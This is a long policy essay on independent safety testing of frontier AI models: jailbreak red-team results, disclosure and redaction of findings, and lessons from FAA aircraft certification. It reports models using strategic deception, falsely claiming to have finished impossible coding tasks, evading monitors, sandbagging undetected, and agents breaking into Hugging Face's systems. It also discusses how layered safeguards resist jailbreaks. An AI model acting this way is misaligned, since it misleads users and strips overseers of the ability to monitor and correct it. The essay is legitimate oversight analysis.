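| April 2026 | UK institute, GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards | Universal jailbreak after six hours |
| June 2026 | Governments, private testers and Anthropic staff, Fable 5's safeguards | No universal jailbreak before launch in thousands of hours |
| July 2026 | UK institute, GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |
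| July 2026 | FAR.AI, four leading models | More than a hundredfold difference in the cost of breaking them |

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the improvement in the second row at roughly 40-fold, though only for certain categories of malicious request, and adds that every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the leader of the institute's red team said that a universal jailbreak on a single model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. Excellent biology filters therefore don't show that a model is safe in other respects. He attributed the gains to developers' investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models, which is encouraging because it means developers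 can increase protection by investing in it.

FAR.AI's comparison also suggests that investment in safeguards matters. It tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to jailbreak. Criminals can choose the least protected model that is capable enough, so one developer's excellent safeguards do little to protect the public if a rival's comparable model is cheap to jailbreak.

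GPT-5.6 Sol scored well in FAR.AI's test, but the UK institute succeeded against it in every round. OpenAI had given the institute the exact wording of its policies, the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on which messages the classifiers had flagged. Criminals have none of these. The institute's results therefore show that well-informed experts can quickly find serious weaknesses, while FAR.AI's are closer to what an ordinary attacker would face. Developers need tests like the institute's to improve their safeguards, but FAR.AI's results are a better guide to how dangerous the product is today, as long as nobody leaks the information that the institute had.

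The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the "hours" for GPT-5.6 show that safeguards against hacking still failed within about a working day of expert effort in mid-2026. They do not show that progress has stopped, because the institute may have had different access and the newer model had different safeguards. Fable 5 did better against a group that included the same institute. According to Anthropic, no tester had found a universal jailbreak by the June takedown. It would be unwise to rank the two models on these results without knowing how each team spent its hours.

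### When a tester advises against release

Testers usually describe what they found and leave the decision to the developer, but in 2025 Apollo Research also made a recommendation. Anthropic had hired it to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for deception and sabotage. Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but the rate of deception was so high that it advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally".

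Anthropic printed this advice in the model's system card, along with its reply. Its own staff had seen much the same behavior. They attributed it largely to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful "system prompts", the standing instructions that a business gives a model before customers use it. They discovered that they had accidentally left out the only training dataset that dealt with harmful system prompts. Restoring good behavior took several other changes as well. Anthropic also pointed out that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that none used a typical instruction to be helpful and honest. Even so, it called the increase in deception over an earlier Claude model highly concerning.

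Anthropic released the final Claude Opus 4 without results from Apollo's tests. It believed, based on its own similar scenarios, that the final model behaved roughly like others already on the market. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it strange that Anthropic received such advice and then didn't hire Apollo again for the final model. The commenter thought companies that neither admit nor deal with such risks were far worse.

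Few developers would publish a tester's advice against their own product, and Anthropic's explanation of the cause is specific and plausible. But Apollo had already built the tests, and running them again on the final model would have checked the company's belief. The model may well have passed, which would also have been useful to know.

Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a later stage, on a checkpoint that represented the final model. In 29% of samples, the model lied about having completed an impossible programming task, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. It showed little deception on the other tests, and Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophe through scheming. OpenAI published the 29% figure in the system card and released the model. The release is defensible because a coding assistant that falsely reports success is mainly a problem for its user.

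### Whether a finding has ever stopped a release

Fable 5 is the clearest case of an outside finding taking a frontier model off the market. Users lost access on the evening of June 12 and regained it on July 1. But the model was already public, the finding came from an investor's researchers, and the government used export controls to force the suspension after Anthropic refused to withdraw the model. The controls affected every customer at once, so they were much blunter than the limit that American aviation regulators placed on Boeing's production. The United States has no formal licensing of AI models, yet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* reports.

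OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra, saying on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes that judgment to internal evaluations. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It held back some larger training runs for longer and resumed one of them on August 28. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI released Astra on September 3.

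A year earlier, OpenAI had postponed its first open-weight model in years, which anyone would be able to download. TechCrunch's *OpenAI delays the release of its open model, again* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company needed time for more safety tests. He did not mention any finding by outsiders.

No developer appears to have publicly attributed a delay to an outside tester's finding. Such delays may have gone unannounced, since a company has no reason to announce that it needs another week for repairs. They may also be rare because developers have less disruptive options. Anthropic, for example, gave Fable 5 a very broad biology classifier that blocked many harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. A developer can therefore respond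 to a serious finding by blocking more requests or restricting who may use a feature, while keeping its launch date.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation based on a confidential report about the safeguards, and the company then decides. Readers of a system card see the outcome but can seldom tell how much an outside finding influenced it. OpenAI says that it mitigated "all findings" from the four private organizations that tested GPT-5.6 before launch, but only that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks the UK institute reported. It adds that the institute expected more testing to reveal similar ones. OpenAI therefore appears to have launched GPT-5.6 knowing that experts could probably break its hacking safeguards again.

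A few dates would make the influence of testing much easier to judge. A system card could give the planned launch date when testing began, the date of each serious finding and its repair, and the last version that each outsider tested. GPT-5.6's private testers received access on June 3, and OpenAI published the system card on July 9. Without the original plan, nobody outside can say whether their findings cost OpenAI a day. None of this would help an attacker, although competitors might learn something about the company's schedule. (Findings that never reach a system card are a separate problem.)

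### Whether other safeguards can excuse a known flaw

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for every model. Developers argue that a product with known flaws can be safe enough if its other safeguards would still prevent serious harm.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it compares to a safety margin. A minor jailbreak lets the user get answers to requests within this margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous, but not to the requests that the classifiers are mainly meant to block. By this account, Amazon's researchers only got answers to requests within the margin.

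OpenAI argues that a severe attack takes many successful steps. A hacker who uses an AI agent to break into a bank needs dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the work becomes slow and expensive, and the monitoring system has many chances to detect the attack. The monitors flagged 80.6% of a deliberately difficult set of hacking examples and 94.8% of a similar set for biology. If they missed the other 19.4% of hacking examples at random, a hacker who needed to get five such messages through would succeed about once in 3,600 tries (0.194⁵ ≈ 0.00027).

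But a skilled attacker who discovers what the monitor fails to recognize can use it in all five messages, and then the chance of success is close to that of getting one message through. A universal jailbreak works this way. Some of the UK institute's attacks on GPT-5.6 let the model finish long hacking tasks, and they appeared to preserve its abilities on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI's argument is therefore convincing for a narrow jailbreak that works on a single request, but much weaker for the kind of flaw that the institute found in every round.

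OpenAI recognizes this difference and therefore gives priority to universal jailbreaks. The results of its best internal attack are also some evidence that layered safeguards help. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the hacking tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the other safeguards held the attack's success rate to 10%, even before the repairs. That is still a high rate for tasks that involve breaking into real kinds of software.

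Account bans are often the last layer of defense, and testers rarely test them. OpenAI turned off bans for the UK institute in 2025 so the institute's experts could work efficiently. Bans protect better against developing a jailbreak than against reusing one, because someone who buys a finished jailbreak doesn't need hundreds of failed attempts that could trigger a ban. A developer should therefore give a working jailbreak to a team with ordinary accounts and measure how much the team achieves before the company notices.

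Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened. The break-in occurred during internal testing, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented it. Still, a flaw in a model affects both settings, and monitoring that works within seconds on customers' chats but takes a week inside the company amounts to two separate safeguards. OpenAI has since added more monitoring and isolated its test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic now also promise round-the-clock responses to newly reported jailbreaks, and Anthropic invites researchers to submit suspected ones for Fable 5 through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne.

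Stronger blocking also hinders defenders. Moussouris argued that defenders need AI models to find vulnerabilities so they can keep up with attackers. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-5.6* that defending software involves much of the same work as attacking it. This is the best reason to tolerate some minor jailbreaks, since a developer that tried to close every one would also stop many people from repairing their own code. It does not apply in the same way to biology, where far fewer ordinary users need the answers that the filters block.

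The defense fails almost completely for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot add a filter, ban an account or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, as Altman acknowledged when he delayed OpenAI's open model. Any flaw in the model's training remains in the copies people keep.

A developer may leave a flaw in a hosted model and argue that other safeguards cover it. This argument is credible if the developer names those safeguards and lets outsiders attack them with the flaw still present. The developer should also say what would make it stop relying on them, such as the jailbreak becoming public. Nuclear plants that rely on compensatory measures have a regulator to examine them, while AI developers mostly approve their own.

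OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. When testers told the model to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks, and it could deliberately underperform without detection. OpenAI released it with additional monitoring and argued that it was in any case less likely to break safety rules. The new monitoring system checks actions as well as reasoning, but more monitoring is an awkward remedy for a model that has become better at evading monitors, so the case for release depended heavily on the claim about Astra's conduct. On September 28, less than four weeks after the release, the AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations Astra attacked the software supply chain (the components that other people's programs rely on) without authorization more often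 than earlier OpenAI models had.

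## Who gets to see the findings

Customers could read the AI Security Institute's warning about Astra and decide how far to trust the model with their code. But many findings never reach customers, because the developer's contract with the tester limits who may read them.

### What each reader can do with a finding

If testers discover a universal jailbreak that gets past a model's biology filter, five groups could use that information, and they need different amounts of it.

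| Reader | What they can do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Reproduce the attack and repair the filter | The full attack |
| Developer's board | Delay the launch, or make managers justify it | The severity, the repair plan and the tester's own opinion |
| Regulator | Check the developer's account and use any legal powers it has | Evidence that supports or contradicts that account |
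| Other developers | Try the attack on their own models | Enough detail to rebuild the attack |
| Public | Choose another product, check the tester's reasoning, press for new rules | The result, its uncertainty and the test conditions |

The board can easily miss a finding, because managers normally decide what it reads and may want to launch on time. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter demands that embedded evaluators have direct access to boards, which would help prevent this. The letter also asks companies to limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements.

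*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends openness by default, with three levels of detail. Developers may need everything, including the vulnerabilities. Trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive sensitive material under controls. The public should learn what the evaluators tested, how they tested it, and how uncertain the result is, but nothing that would help an attacker. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Publishing such ranges helps readers compare models without revealing how to attack them.

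### Coordinated disclosure in software

In software security, the routine for telling these groups in order is called coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the software's maker, the company repairs it, and the researcher then publishes. The researcher normally sets a deadline, because otherwise the company could postpone the repair indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days. If a patch arrives in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets seven days.

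The routine is harder to follow when a flaw affects several companies. In June 2017, Project Zero told chipmakers about weaknesses, later named Meltdown and Spectre, in the processors of most computers. The companies kept the weaknesses secret for seven months while they and operating-system makers prepared repairs, but the news came out several days before the agreed date. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not informed the government's cybersecurity officials before the news became public. Companies that coordinate with each other can therefore leave out a public body that needs to know.

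Researchers have already applied the routine to AI. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that they could make ChatGPT output passages from its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They also warned that blocking their attack would not remove the memorized text from the model. A software patch normally removes the bug, but blocking an attack on an AI model may leave the underlying weakness in place. Testers should therefore publish the existence and severity of a jailbreak when the deadline passes, but keep the method private for longer.

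### Flaws that several models share

An attack developed on one company's model may work on another's. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built attacks using freely downloadable models and tried them on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% of the time on Claude. These models are now old, but the gap shows why a developer cannot assume that a flaw it considers minor is minor for its competitors.

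Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed extending coordinated disclosure to AI flaws in general. They wanted three changes:

- Researchers would use a standard report form, with details such as the system's version, the policy that the flaw violates and the people it could harm, and would follow agreed rules of good-faith conduct.
- Developers would run disclosure programs for a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
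- A coordination center would pass each report to every developer and other organization that the flaw might affect.

The center would help most with flaws that several developers' models share. A tester who finds a jailbreak under a confidentiality agreement with one developer may be unable to warn the others. The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but such an agreement relies on companies to report bad news about their own products, and it does not cover developers outside the forum. An independent center could warn every developer at once and set a common publication date. Otherwise, the first company to announce its repair could alert criminals to the same flaw in other companies' unrepaired models.

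Including so many kinds of flaw would be fairer to people harmed by AI, since a biased hiring model can do damage without any security breach. It would also bring in many more reports, some about a single odd answer that nobody can reproduce. The center would need staff to sort them. It would also need strong security, because a collection of unfixed jailbreaks for every leading model would be an obvious target for thieves.

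### OpenAI's principles for outside assessors

On September 22, 2026, OpenAI published four areas it wants outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time to fix problems before the findings are published and could request redactions. If assessors can refuse those requests, these terms are less restrictive than those in OpenAI's earlier contract excerpts, which required written approval.

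Delaying publication of a jailbreak makes sense because the company needs time to fix it. But OpenAI also wants assessors to examine its "safety cases", structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff followed the conditions it sets, and whether training rewards deception. If an assessor found that a team had ignored one of those conditions, criminals could not exploit the finding, so a delay would mainly give the company time to prepare its response. A sensible contract would give the company up to 90 days to fix exploitable flaws and, as in METR's pilot, about a week to correct factual errors in other findings.

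### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, usually with access to material the public could not see. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but other evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it.

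The October review covered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

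Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions before publication.

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research drew on far more private evidence. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR spent August 12 to October 29 examining internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewing researchers. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main benchmark analysis gave a figure of 1.9 times, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not have been surprised by a true rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. It attributed roughly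 80% of the increase to AI, though it called this estimate subjective.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on the same day. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, and it thought Anthropic had understated how much AI was accelerating its work. Anthropic wrote in the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was accurate,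 but readers could easily have assumed a much lower number.

Anthropic's redactions left readers of the November assessment with METR's main conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. Anthropic told METR it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

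Anthropic's legal powers were therefore a poor predictor of how much it would remove. It had a complete veto in October and changed nothing, then cut heavily in November, when METR had the right to disclose the cuts. The most likely explanation is that METR had seen much more information in November that competitors would want. If so, embedded evaluators, who now have deeper access, will reach better-informed conclusions that outsiders find harder to check.

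The redactions have since led to a dispute with a British House of Commons committee, which asked Anthropic for the full report on November 27. Pip White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He has the better argument, because Anthropic's stated concern is what competitors might learn, and a confidential copy would not go to competitors. The remaining risk is that the report leaks, which Anthropic could make less likely by letting the committee's advisers read it in a secure room.

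### An American exercise that NIST never published

METR at least publishes its conclusions, whereas NIST published nothing about a red-teaming exercise it held in October 2024 with Rumman Chowdhury's organization, Humane Intelligence. Will Knight described the exercise for WIRED in *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (2025). A few dozen AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, attacking several AI systems, including a version of Meta's Llama model and a program that generates video avatars. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by producing misinformation or leaking personal data.

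The exercise also tested NIST's own framework for assessing AI risks, and participants found some of its categories too poorly defined to be useful. Companies using the framework could have learned from this, and NIST could have explained it without describing any attacks.

NIST finished its report near the end of the Biden administration. People familiar with the matter told Knight that the agency withheld it, along with several other AI documents, for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. One source said getting papers out had become very difficult even under Biden, and compared the situation to research on climate change and cigarettes. These accounts are anonymous, and neither NIST nor the Commerce Department commented. Nobody appears to have cited misuse or trade secrets as the reason. In July 2025, the new administration's AI Action Plan called for a similar exercise,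 in which academics would look for vulnerabilities in AI systems, even though the government already had the results of the first one.

Government testers have no product to sell, but they can have political reasons to withhold findings. The simplest protection is for the agency to announce a publication date before testing starts and to give any outside partner the right to publish a safe summary if the agency misses that date.

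### Weighing secrecy against publication

The danger of misuse justifies withholding the method of an attack, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the result. A published success rate could direct criminals to the least protected model, but they can find that model by trying several. A hospital choosing a chatbot usually has no staff who could do the same. SecureBio decides what is too dangerous to publish by using an established list of material that models should refuse to provide, or by consulting academics, civil society and governments. Either method is better than leaving the decision to the developer, which might call a finding dangerous because it is embarrassing.

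Trade secrets are harder to judge from outside. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what it cannot share. Withholding this information may serve safety as well as profit, since a company that wants the industry to slow down should not publish methods that would speed it up. Byrne concludes instead that developers put competition with their peers ahead of public safety. Both views could be right about the same redaction. Setting an expiry date for redactions would help, because training methods quickly become outdated. If Anthropic released the November evidence after a year, competitors would probably gain little, and researchers could check whether METR had interpreted it correctly.

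Contamination, where a model trains on published test questions, is the easiest problem to solve. ISED recommends holding back a large share of the questions, much as SecureBio does with one set of its tasks. Testers can still publish every score.

But secrecy makes selective reporting easy. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that any one test has a 50% chance of finding. A developer commissions five independent tests and may choose which to publish. The chance that all five find the flaw is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so even if every report is honest, the developer has about a 97% chance of getting at least one that misses the flaw. Medical researchers faced the same problem with drug trials, and many countries now require companies to register trials in advance. AI developers could announce each outside test when it begins, with the tester's name and the risk under study.

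Loss of accountability is the more serious problem because the methods are so unsettled. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. She points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that a model may score well on alignment benchmarks because its training taught it to game them. In a mature field, an expert's verdict can be enough on its own because other experts would apply much the same test. METR's staff looked at the same evidence in November and did not all agree. Outsiders have a stronger claim to see the evidence when informed people disagree about it.

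### What a redaction statement can do

One easy remedy is for the tester to state whether redactions affected its conclusions, as METR and SecureBio do. METR stated near the top of its report on its four-company pilot that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. A list of what was removed is more useful, because readers can judge for themselves whether the omissions matter. When a reader asked about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato replied that METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none of this affected the conclusions.

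Testers can also review the developer's redactions. METR read the full report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which also covers the redactions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the full version contained five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one. METR also tries to mark any conclusion in the updated review that draws on private evidence.

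Such statements work only if the developer cannot remove them. Under the October terms, Anthropic could have removed the sentence disclosing that it could make cuts. The right METR had in November to disclose redactions was therefore an improvement, and every testing contract should include it.

Even an honest statement about redactions can reassure readers too much. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions in November, so it could truthfully have written that the redactions had not changed them, but readers would still have been unable to check those conclusions. A tester should therefore say both whether it would have concluded anything different in an unredacted report and whether readers could reach the same conclusion from what remains. For GPT-5, METR addressed the first point, and the list of omissions suggests that readers could largely have reached the same conclusion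 from the published report. In November they plainly could not, and METR deserves credit for making that clear.

The tester is still vouching for its own work. A government institute or a rival evaluator could fix this by reading the complete report in confidence and publishing a short note on whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute already handles unrepaired jailbreaks for Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could probably be trusted with training data too. If it agreed with METR, Byrne's committee would have good grounds to accept the November findings without reading Anthropic's secrets.

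## Aviation: certification, audits and covert tests

A second institute could check METR's conclusions about Anthropic only if Anthropic agreed to share the evidence. American aviation regulators do not depend on such agreement. No airline may carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved the design, and the manufacturer must supply evidence to get that approval. Even so, in 2017 the FAA approved an airliner with a fatal flaw. Throughout the 1990s, the FAA's undercover testers reported that airport screening was failing, but the failures continued.

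### Approving a design

An airliner needs three approvals. The first, a type certificate, covers the design. When a manufacturer applies, the FAA decides which airworthiness standards the design must meet and writes special conditions for features the standards do not cover. The manufacturer then uses calculations, laboratory tests and test flights to show that the design meets each requirement, such as that the structure can bear 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. Someone with legal authority makes a "finding of compliance" for each requirement, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft themselves.

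The second approval, a production certificate, lets the manufacturer build copies once it has shown that its quality system will ensure they match the approved design. Finally, each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. The FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate, or ground every aircraft of a type.

Under this system, the manufacturer has to show that its design is safe, whereas an outside tester of an AI model usually has to show that something is wrong with it. But the manufacturer's proof covers only the dangers written into a standard or a special condition. The proof is also less complete for a new version of an old aircraft, because the manufacturer can apply to amend the existing certificate and the FAA then concentrates on what has changed. The thoroughness of the review therefore depends heavily on who decides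 which changes are important.

### Company engineers who sign for the FAA

The FAA has too few engineers to make every finding itself. Federal law lets it delegate examinations, tests and inspections to qualified private people, including employees of the company seeking approval. Delegation takes two main forms.

In the older form, the FAA appoints individual engineers, known as designated engineering representatives. Some work for manufacturers and others are independent consultants. The FAA considers each candidate's technical knowledge, experience and familiarity with its rules, and limits the appointment to a specialty such as structures or engines.

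The newer form, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), covers a whole organization. A company must show that it has enough qualified staff, suitable facilities and experience with the FAA's procedures, and must follow an FAA-approved manual. Employees in its ODA unit then make findings on the FAA's behalf while the company pays their salaries. Boeing chose the members of its own unit when it developed the 737 MAX.

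The FAA can withdraw any delegation at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate. Withdrawing all of Boeing's authority would leave the FAA with a huge amount of work, so it takes back particular tasks instead. In 2019, it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025, it returned part of this work to Boeing, and the two began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

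The case for delegation resembles the case for embedding evaluators in AI companies. An engineer who has worked on a design for years knows where to look and can raise a problem while it is still cheap to fix. But the engineer also reports to a manager who has to meet a delivery schedule. In September 2025, the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations in 2023 and 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the ODA unit to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, even though the member considered the plane noncompliant.

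### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. Both aircraft were 737 MAXs with new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). In each case, a faulty reading from a single sensor made the software push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

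Boeing officials mentioned the MCAS software at meetings with the FAA in 2012 and 2013, as Insurance Journal (2020) reports, but they concentrated on the aircraft's larger engines and other differences from earlier 737s. They presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system and indicated that it would not activate often. The FAA therefore did not review it in detail.

In 2016, during test flights, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could push the nose down harder in some conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found Boeing sent the FAA no certification documents about this change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. Courthouse News reports that the FAA staff who decided how much training pilots would need did not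 know either.

In 2021, the inspector general's office published a second report, on why the FAA's procedures had not caught the problem. The FAA "relies on the manufacturer to identify which changes from previous aircraft models are significant", according to the report, as quoted in The Columbian. Boeing had not identified MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the inspectors also found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of Boeing's ODA unit. They made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them.

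The DOT Office of Inspector General nevertheless concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so an auditor who checked only compliance with procedures might have found nothing wrong. An adversarial tester trying to make the aircraft crash in a simulator would have had a better chance, because they could have fed it a false sensor reading and watched what the software did. The tester would still have needed to know that MCAS existed and to have the version with the 2016 change.

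Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee investigated whistleblowers' complaints for about 20 months and concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced an FAA simulator test during recertification of the repaired 737 MAX. The test measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. A safety case that relies on pilots to correct a fault depends on an accurate estimate of how quickly they will notice it. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, after a grounding of 20 months.

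### The 2020 reform

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how the system can fail, and to update that information as the design changes. Under this requirement, Boeing could not have left the 2016 change to MCAS out of its submissions on the grounds that it considered the system a minor modification.

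The act also bars the FAA from delegating findings about a critical design feature until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. Since 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new member of an airliner manufacturer's ODA unit, and managers who interfere with a member's work can be fined.

These changes protect unit members but do not make them independent, because they still work for the manufacturer. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the act reported that Boeing had reorganized its unit in ways that reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still influence members' pay and furlough ranking. It is also hard to fine a manufacturer for interference when the pressure takes the form of a smaller raise than expected.

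### The 2024 production audit

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators later found that the aircraft had probably left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. The design was sound, so the failure was in production, which the second and third approvals are meant to control.

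The FAA temporarily grounded the MAX 9 in the United States and audited Boeing's production line. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, and Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, failed 7 of 13, according to Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024). The New York Times obtained these scores from an FAA presentation, according to BusinessLIVE (2024). The FAA published the kinds of problems it had found but not the scores, because its investigation was still open. FLYING's *FAA Boeing Audit Illuminates 737 Production Issues* gives Spirit's failures as six, possibly a confusion with the six audits it passed.

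Boeing's 37% failure rate is the share of product audits it failed, not the share of its aircraft that were unsafe. Each audit examined one part of the production process, and a failure could be minor or grave. At least some failures were relevant to the accident, because Boeing failed a check involving the door plug and Spirit failed one on how workers installed it. The FAA's head, Michael Whitaker, said the problems went beyond paperwork and included how Boeing managed its tools and the order in which people did the work.

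In late January 2024, before it finished the audit, the FAA barred Boeing from raising 737 MAX production above 38 aircraft a month. In March, Rappler reports, Whitaker said that the FAA and Boeing hoped to agree within 30 days on the milestones Boeing would have to meet before raising the rate. Boeing built fewer than 38 a month for more than a year, partly because it was repairing its own processes, so at first the limit mainly restricted future growth. In October 2025, after inspecting the production lines again, the FAA let Boeing increase production to 42 a month. Boeing planned further increases in steps of five.

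The limit gave Boeing a strong reason to cooperate. The company sells aircraft years before it builds them, so a lower production rate delays much of its income. The FAA did not have to prove in court that each failed check was dangerous, and airlines could keep flying their existing aircraft after inspecting them. An AI regulator might want a similar measure, since blocking a developer's next release or expansion would be easier to justify than withdrawing a product that people already depend on.

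### The FAA's red team before September 2001

Certification and production audits compare an aircraft or a factory with written requirements. Airport screening has to stop people who are trying to get past it, so testing it is much closer to red teaming an AI model. The FAA set up a team to test screening in 1990, after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland in 1988. The team, which had four to eight members at any time, travelled to airports in the United States and abroad, usually unannounced, and tried to get fake bombs and other forbidden items past the screeners, who then worked for contractors hired by the airlines.

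The FAA's local offices ran their own tests, but these were much easier to pass than the red team's. An inspector had to place the fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, at an angle that made it plainly visible on the X-ray screen. The red team hid it among other items, as a terrorist would.

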